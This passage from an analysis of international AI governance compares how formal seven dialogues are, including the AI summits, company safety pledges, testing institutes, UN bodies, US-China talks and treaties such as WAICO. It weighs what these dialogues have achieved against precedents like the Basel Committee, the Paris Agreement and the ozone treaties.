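|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | About 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

With weak detection and a penalty of 40, an honest state would expect to lose 2 of its 3 points to false accusations. It would do no better than if both sides raced, so it would have no reason to sign.

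The numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If detection is five times better, the penalty can be one fifth the size. States seldom let an international body impose heavy penalties, so they have more to gain from better monitoring than from harsher threats. Koremenos and colleagues add that a central body can help interpret what it finds, for instance by distinguishing deliberate breaches from excusable ones, which would reduce false alarms.

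Good monitoring may still be out of reach. Ho and colleagues thought it would be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides, although the great powers might share an interest in safe systems. They also suggested that controls on inputs such as computing power could make monitoring more feasible. Counting large data centres is easier than finding out what a company has trained inside them.

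The same condition shows a weakness in the companies' Seoul pledge, which has no formal penalty. If that means *F* is zero, restraint fails even when everyone notices the breach. In practice, a company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff or the trust of regulators, so *F* is probably above zero, but it was evidently not high enough to stop Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause.

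The testing institutes have a mission statement, a coordinator and a fixed list of members, while the United States and China have a channel without published rules. If states designed institutions only to fit the problem, we would expect something closer to the reverse, with the most formal structure for the race and the least for testing methods. The two powers probably lack such a structure because they have not agreed to hold back on anything, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to check. The game shows what an agreement on restraint would require, but not that either government wants one.

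### Scores for fifteen AI bodies

The June 2026 study by Guey and colleagues gives each body one point for each of five institutional features it has. These scores are a rough way to look for patterns across the field, and the table below averages them by entry rule.

| Entry rule | Cases | Average formality, June 2026 | Average with WAICO rescored at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
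| Shared values | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Region | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Open to all states | 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Club | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The June figures suggest that governments set up more institutional structure with partners who share their values. This may be because they find it easier to trust a common secretariat when they already agree on its purpose.

The pattern is fragile because it depends on how WAICO is scored. In June WAICO was only a proposal, and Guey and colleagues gave it 1. Under the July agreement it scores 5 on paper, which raises the average for open bodies from 2.0 to 3.0. A stricter scorer could withhold the points for a secretariat and a budget until WAICO has them, which would lower its score to 3 and the average to 2.5. But Guey and colleagues gave the Council of Europe's convention 4 and classed it as operating although it was not in force, so WAICO should also be scored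 on what its agreement provides.

If WAICO scores 5 and the open group excludes China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which is a declaration and not an organisation, the open bodies average 3.7 and rank above those that screen for values. The regional average depends just as heavily on the European Union's AI Act, a law that scores 5. The African and Southeast Asian texts score 2 each.

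Other coding choices matter too:

- The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul count as two cases although they belong to one series, while the UN's dialogue and scientific panel count as one.
- The OECD now hosts the Global Partnership on AI, according to Velasco and colleagues, so two of the highest scores belong to bodies with the same home.
- The OECD's AI principles score 4, presumably because the OECD has staff and a budget. The African Union has both as well, yet its AI strategy scores 2.
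- The study classes the network of testing institutes as screening for values, although the network has never published an entry rule.

Guey and colleagues published their data so that others could contest such judgements. They present the fifteen cases as a cross-section of the field. Most groups have only three or four cases, so a single new score can move a group's average by a whole point, as WAICO's did.

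The same scores support a simpler explanation, which is that an AI body may have a secretariat mainly because its parent organisation already had one. Eight of the fifteen cases belong to an older organisation with its own staff, such as the OECD, the UN or the African Union, and average 3.4. The other seven average 1.9, or 2.4 with WAICO rescored. Koremenos and colleagues accept that earlier choices constrain later ones in this way, though they consider deliberate design more important.

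Guey and colleagues also expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that the Western-led bodies leave out, with no political test for entry and little overlap with the Global Partnership. Judging by the list of founders, all three predictions have broadly held so far. The overlap is small, with at least three of the 38 founders (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) having also joined the Global Partnership.

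These results are consistent with a rival institution, but also with a club of countries that simply want help with AI. Guey and colleagues think the evidence best supports something similar to the club, a body in which developing countries form a common position and take it to larger forums.

### Where each explanation fails

Pairs of cases allow a better test than averages, because one or two things stay the same while the form changes.

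| Explanation | Fits well | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and ratification | The US–China incident channel | WAICO, a treaty that China ratified in under four months |
| Uncertainty about AI | The two international scientific reports | The Seoul summit and the Council of Europe convention, which took different forms in the same week |
| Confidentiality among rivals | The US–China talks | The summits and the testing network, which handle few secrets |
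| Domestic politics | American use of informal bodies | China's use of both forms under one political system |
| Rival institutions | WAICO | The US–China channel, which challenges no existing body |

China's political system was the same when it signed the WAICO agreement in July and accepted the incident channel in September, so its domestic politics alone cannot explain the difference between these choices. Roger's theory also gives mixed guidance about a country like China, because independent officials might prefer informality, but leaders with few domestic opponents have less need of it.

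Washington's constraints probably explain the form of the US-China channel better than anything in Beijing. China can ratify a treaty quickly, while an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A binding agreement would therefore have been slow and might well have failed. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not from any official's account.

The need for confidentiality may also explain why some dialogues stay informal. An incident channel could expose secrets on both sides, whereas WAICO's work is much less sensitive. This explanation is hard to separate from Washington's attitude to treaties, because the most sensitive talks are also the ones where Washington would least want a treaty.

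Informality can hide disagreement, a risk Lipson would recognise. In 1972 the American and Soviet leaders signed a statement of basic principles for their relationship. It was so vague that it wrongly seemed to show American agreement with the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence, and one scholar called it "a pseudoagreement". The Chinese and American accounts of the AI dialogue use different names for it and carry a similar risk.

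Ministers adopted the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 17 May 2024, and the Seoul AI summit opened four days later. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States took part in both. They were equally uncertain about AI's future each time, so uncertainty can't explain why one process produced a treaty and the other a declaration.

The parent organisation is a better guide to how formal a dialogue will be. The Council of Europe has long worked through treaties, while the summits had no institution behind them. The Council's convention has less enforcement than its legal form might suggest. In *What's left out and why?*, Koremenos examines when states leave punishment under treaties of this kind to informal means.

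The United States signed the convention in September 2024 and launched the testing network that November, under the same president. Neither step needed a vote in Congress, because signing the convention did not ratify it and the network was not based on a treaty. This fits Roger's account well, since in both cases officials could act abroad without first winning support at home.

The idea that informality protects officials' independence fits the later history less well. The American institute lost control of its work in the network when a new administration changed the institute's name and priorities. Because the network had no treaty or law behind it, American officials could work in it without Congress, but the next president could change that work.

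The network could manage without a treaty partly because its members only had to agree on methods, which they could do through an informal body. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) shows how states take collective decisions through such bodies without creating legal obligations or handing over authority. The network's July 2026 guidance is a small example of such a decision.

Koremenos and colleagues expect larger groups to centralise more and to revise their agreements less often, because bargaining among many states takes more time and effort. But as the summits grew, they gained no secretariat, and each host still started a new text. A defender of the theory could answer that the New Delhi declaration called for so little action that no office was needed to coordinate it.

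The scientific reports fit the theory better. According to the theory, governments that don't understand a technology should want to pool research, and two international bodies now do this for them. The UN panel serves far more states than the report that Britain commissioned, and has more elaborate rules for appointments and conflicts of interest.

Across these pairs, American domestic politics explains more about whether a dialogue is formal or informal than any other single factor, and uncertainty about AI explains the least. The first finding needs some caution because the United States appears in most of the pairs. A comparison of African or Southeast Asian agreements might give a different answer.

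An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit certain models would be a much better test. The race game implies that the two governments would need a body that can detect violations. Roger's account implies that American officials would still try to avoid a treaty. Both could be right, since inspectors can work under an agreement that no legislature has ratified. Such an agreement would have a formal inspection body but informal legal status, and the next president could end it as easily as the last one ended the Geneva talks.

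## What the different designs have produced

The seven dialogues have produced many documents and some follow-up, but there is very little proof that the dialogues led anyone to act differently. The table separates results into output (what participants agree on), implementation (what they then do to carry it out) and behaviour change (what they do that they would not have done without the dialogue).

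| Case | Output | Implementation | Behaviour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Four sets of closing texts and a scientific report | Two editions of the report; no official record of other promises | Evidence missing |
| Company pledges and G7 reports | A pledge with 20 signatories; a code of conduct | 12 safety frameworks by December 2025; 35 company reports in 2026 | Probably earlier publication of some frameworks; evidence missing that the pledge delayed or stopped any model |
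| Network of testing institutes | Three joint exercises and one guidance document | Shared software and prompts in later exercises | Closer methods within the exercises; evidence missing for other evaluators |
| UN dialogue and panel | A co-chairs' summary, a report and a brief | The second meeting has a date and co-chairs; the summary contains no commitments to carry out | Evidence missing |
| Unofficial talks | Five statements from the International Dialogues | No official measure that cites them | Evidence missing; only similar wording |
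| US–China talks | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | No published rules, and no announcement that the channel works | Evidence missing |
| Two treaties | A convention and an agreement to found an organisation | One of the five ratifications the convention needs; ratification by China and acceptance by Russia for WAICO | Too early to judge |

Some of these gaps exist because the bodies are new. Researchers have also paid more attention to other questions. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most research on the subject has been about which institutions the world should have, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN as a model.

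Some participants claim that the summits have changed behaviour. Velasco and colleagues credit them with strengthening the position of safety teams inside AI companies. Two of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, so they may have seen this happen. Outsiders would need evidence such as larger safety budgets or delayed launches to confirm it.

### Promises that participants would have kept anyway

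Even a good record of implementation can be misleading. By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states comply with most treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaches. They concluded that punishment matters little. They thought most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or economic change, and that the remedy is consultation and technical help.

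In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member compares two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep.

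Interpreting a compliance rate requires knowing the agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what participants would otherwise have done. The SALT II arms treaty let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, so both could comply while carrying out much of their existing plans. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was precise and legally binding, yet most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it.

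Downs and colleagues use a model to show how the depth of an agreement depends on punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them equally. The larger the agreed cut, the more a country gains by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, the threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation for ever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Countries unwilling to punish each other therefore have to settle for small cuts, and their compliance will appear very high.

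The same arithmetic applies to company pledges. Suppose 20 companies promise something that 19 of them had already planned, and all 20 do it. Compliance is 100 per cent, but the promise changed what only one company did. If they instead promise something harder that only two had planned, and ten do it, compliance falls to 50 per cent but the promise changed what eight companies did. Compliance with the Seoul pledge's promise to publish a framework was 60 per cent, and the pledge can account for at most eight of the twelve frameworks.

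Publishing a document is also the cheap part of the pledge. No comparable count exists for the expensive part, the promise to stop.

### Can a shallow agreement become deeper?

A weak first agreement may still be worthwhile if participants build on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers think declarations and shared norms are the most governments can achieve soon, and that these could lead to later agreements.

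The ozone treaties are probably the best precedent for shallow agreements that governments later strengthen. The 1985 Vienna Convention required no specific cuts. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation can deepen but argue that enforcement usually has to grow with it. Under the earlier global trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers further, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The ozone agreements fit this pattern too, since they restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and members later added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

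Four kinds of evidence would help to show whether AI agreements are deepening or only recording what participants already wanted:

- **Earlier plans.** Company documents from before May 2024 could show which safety frameworks were already on the way.
- **Companies that did not sign.** If similar developers outside the Seoul pledge published frameworks at the same rate, the pledge probably added little.
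- **Costly moments.** Participants who keep a promise after it becomes expensive are doing more than following their original plans.
- **Later agreements.** If cooperation is deepening, new texts should ask for more and include better ways to check it.

There is already some public evidence on the last two. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when it judged that the drawbacks of stopping alone were too great, which supports the sceptical view, although it is only one company. The summit texts also became less demanding between Seoul and New Delhi. On the other hand, the European and Californian rules combine stricter promises with penalties, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but it is unclear what part the pledge played in them.

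The testing institutes have moved from comparing scores to writing common guidance. This is progress, but it is weak evidence for or against either view, because an institute gains little by abandoning a method it has agreed to share.

### Bank capital and greenhouse gases

Two older arrangements have longer records. Neither proves what will work for AI, but both had features that some AI dialogues have copied.

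The central bank governors of ten large economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. No treaty created it, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital, the money that absorbs losses, equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans would need $8 million of capital.

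More than 100 countries eventually put this standard into their own rules. Among major banks in the original group of countries, the average capital ratio rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. But the average was above the minimum from the start, so the selection problem applies here too. The evidence is stronger for weakly capitalised banks, which seem to have raised their ratios in response to the rule. However, investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital, and the two effects are hard to separate.

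The committee's members had an unusual advantage because they supervised banks at home and could often write the rules they agreed on into domestic regulation. They also had leverage over others. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard, and foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York or London had reason to fear it would apply to them. Japan, whose banks were the main competitors, was also on the committee.

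Peer pressure has had less effect. Since 2012 members have reviewed one another's national rules and published the grades. In 2014 the reviewers graded the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept some of the exemptions that led to the grade.

Under the "pledge and review" system of the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country must submit a climate target and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no international legal duty to meet it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) says that negotiators weakened the agreement so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and that the weaker terms applied to every other country too.

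The Paris Agreement has had mixed results. When governments adopted it, projections put warming this century at about 3 to 3.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. The improvement cannot all be credited to the agreement, since solar power and batteries also became much cheaper. Global emissions still rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024. Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline, and 64 had done so by the end of September.

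| Condition | Basel Committee | Paris Agreement | AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who can make rules at home | Yes, bank supervisors | Partly; many governments need their legislatures | The EU AI Office is a regulator; the British and American institutes are not |
| An agreed measure | Ratio of capital to assets | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None for dangerous capability or adequate safeguards |
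| Permanent staff | At the Bank for International Settlements | UN climate secretariat | For the UN bodies and the G7 reports; none for the summits or the Seoul pledge |
| Review of what participants did | Members review national rules | Experts review national reports | None official for the Seoul pledge; the OECD does not verify G7 reports |
| Main rivals take part | Yes, including Japan | China remains; the United States has left twice | Sometimes, as at the summits and the UN |

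The testing network most resembles the early Basel Committee, a small group of technical officials who wrote standards without a treaty. Unlike the committee, it has no direct way to get its standards into national rules, and China is not a member. The G7 reporting scheme is more like the Paris Agreement. It has repeated reports and a permanent staff, but no expert review and no common measure that would let readers add up the reported results.

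An agreed measure may be the hardest condition to meet. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and a capital ratio means roughly the same thing in Tokyo as in London. The institutes' first exercise showed that AI tests are not yet that consistent. Their work on testing methods therefore matters more than its modest output suggests, because nobody can properly review an AI pledge without comparable results.

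### More members or stronger promises

Cihon and colleagues describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which a body can either admit everyone and ask for little or ask for a lot and lose members. Large groups also take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent.

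In much of the AI record, more demanding agreements have fewer backers. The Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds has the support of 27 countries, the vaguer New Delhi Declaration has 89, and the more demanding Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories.

The dilemma may be less severe than it looks. In *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017) examined which features of environmental treaties affect how many states join. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance increased participation, and procedures for settling disputes tended to as well. WAICO's rapid growth is consistent with the finding on assistance, since its main attraction is help with skills and technology.

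If the finding carries over to AI, a summit host could add the public register and travel funding that participants in the Swiss workshop requested without losing many countries, but would probably lose some by adding a numerical risk threshold. However, states may accept monitoring mainly when a treaty requires little of them. Governments might be more resistant to monitoring of a promise to test AI models before release, because it could expose trade secrets.

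Founders can also begin with a committed group and admit others later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that admitting states in order of their preferences greatly eases the trade-off, and they test the idea on the European Union and 20 environmental bodies. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, on the world trade system, argues that a trade-off can emerge as a body grows even if none existed at its founding.

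Starting small and then expanding works in the EU because new members must accept the existing rules. The summits also started small and grew, but countries could attend the New Delhi summit without first endorsing the texts from Bletchley or Seoul. The testing network could still set such a condition by requiring new members to accept its July 2026 guidance, although it has admitted none since its launch.

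### Speed and changes of government

Informal agreements are quick to make. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI could change several times in that period, so a governance body that took as long to set up might start with rules for obsolete systems.

An informal agreement can end when the government that made it leaves office, as the Geneva channel did, but a treaty gives only partial protection against this. The Paris Agreement was designed so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, which also allowed a later president to leave without it. The United States withdrew in 2020, returned in 2021 and was out again by early 2026.

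The Paris Agreement survived American withdrawal because the other parties carried on. The testing network also survived when American participation declined in 2025, even though it has no treaty. A bilateral channel ends if either side withdraws. In these cases, survival depended more on how many participants could continue without the one that left than on legal form.

Continuing without the United States achieves less in AI governance than in climate policy. The other parties to the Paris Agreement can still cut their own emissions, but the testing network's other members cannot easily test an unreleased American model if the company and the US government refuse access.

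National law and administrative routine can also preserve an agreement. Bank supervisors kept applying the 1988 capital standard after elections because it had become part of their ordinary rules. WAICO is too new to have gone through a change of government in any important member.

### Who checks the promises

A summit series without a secretariat can change its subject easily, but participants' promises can also be forgotten. Velasco and colleagues wanted ministers and technical officials to meet between summits, partly to track earlier commitments. They also saw the next summit as a deadline that kept participants accountable.

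That worked once, for the Seoul frameworks, because the pledge specified a date and a document that anyone could look for, while most summit promises specify neither.

The history of oil tanker rules shows that compliance can depend heavily on what an agreement requires. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Inspectors could rarely observe a discharge, and ships released three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks to keep it from mixing with oil. Port officials could check the equipment and detain a ship without a certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect.

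The AI equivalent would be to replace a promise to "manage risks responsibly" with something an outsider can inspect, such as an independent laboratory's test report before release. But a promise that is easy to check is useful only if keeping it also reduces the danger. A separate ballast tank physically keeps oil and water apart, whereas a company can publish a framework and still release a dangerous model.

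Two or three people could follow up on promises by keeping a register of them and asking for an update before each summit. Hosts could still choose new subjects, but they would have to say openly when they dropped an old one.

### One body or many

In 2020, before any of the seven cases had begun, Cihon and colleagues asked whether one central organisation should govern AI and found good arguments on both sides.

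A central body would have more authority than separate ones. The WTO's rules, for example, are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

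A central body is slow to build and may adapt badly afterwards. Companies would have a single target for lobbying, and a public failure could discredit better proposals for years. With many bodies, some can fail while others continue, and governments can move a blocked issue to another body. This "forum shopping" helped campaigners get a ban on landmines, but powerful states have also used it to escape rules they disliked.

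Cihon and colleagues stayed neutral and recommended watching whether the different bodies contradicted one another, coordinated, and filled gaps without being told to.

The AI bodies do fairly well at avoiding conflicting rules, mainly because few have rules that could conflict. Coordination is weaker, as the two overlapping scientific reports show. The gaps are the most serious problem. Many bodies publish principles or discuss access to AI, but none of the seven cases has an independent inspector who can check whether a company has stopped training a model.

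This pattern fits the finding by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg that many AI institutions do similar jobs. The bodies differ more in their priorities. In the fifteen cases that Guey and colleagues coded, none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies focused mainly on development, while six of the other seven did. Merging bodies would therefore risk losing some of the subjects they cover, and it would not add the missing inspectors.

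Different rules can also serve the same purpose. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) analysed 327 documents on AI from four international groupings, published between 2015 and 2024. To make AI fair, Asia-Pacific countries used supervised trials of new products, Southeast Asian countries required safeguards in algorithms, and the African Union sought more representative data. The researchers concluded that effective governance does not need identical rules everywhere.

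That conclusion is more convincing for fairness than for extreme risks. A hospital in Kenya can use a different fairness test from one in Japan without harming Japanese patients. But if one country lets a developer publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, stricter rules elsewhere offer limited protection. The study examined official documents, which cannot show whether any of these methods made AI fairer in practice.

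Overlap is more clearly a burden for those with few staff. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* summarises a discussion in which participants said that reconciling different requirements is hardest for smaller organisations and public bodies. Governments have a similar problem. In July 2026 alone, Kenya had reason to follow the UN dialogue in Geneva, the testing network's meeting in Seoul and the signing of the WAICO agreement.

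Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a "network of networks" can respond to AI better than a central system. Aneja and Gupta suggest a version for the UN dialogue, in which permanent regional meetings would have their own resources and help set the dialogue's priorities. This could bring in more local evidence, but it would add meetings unless governments closed or combined others.

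A single organisation is unlikely to solve the main problem. Cihon and colleagues warn that the obstacle may be geopolitical, and a merger would not make the United States or China accept inspections. As a smaller step, they suggest that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordination board regularly review how the different bodies fit together. The UN board would be the better choice, because China does not belong to the OECD.
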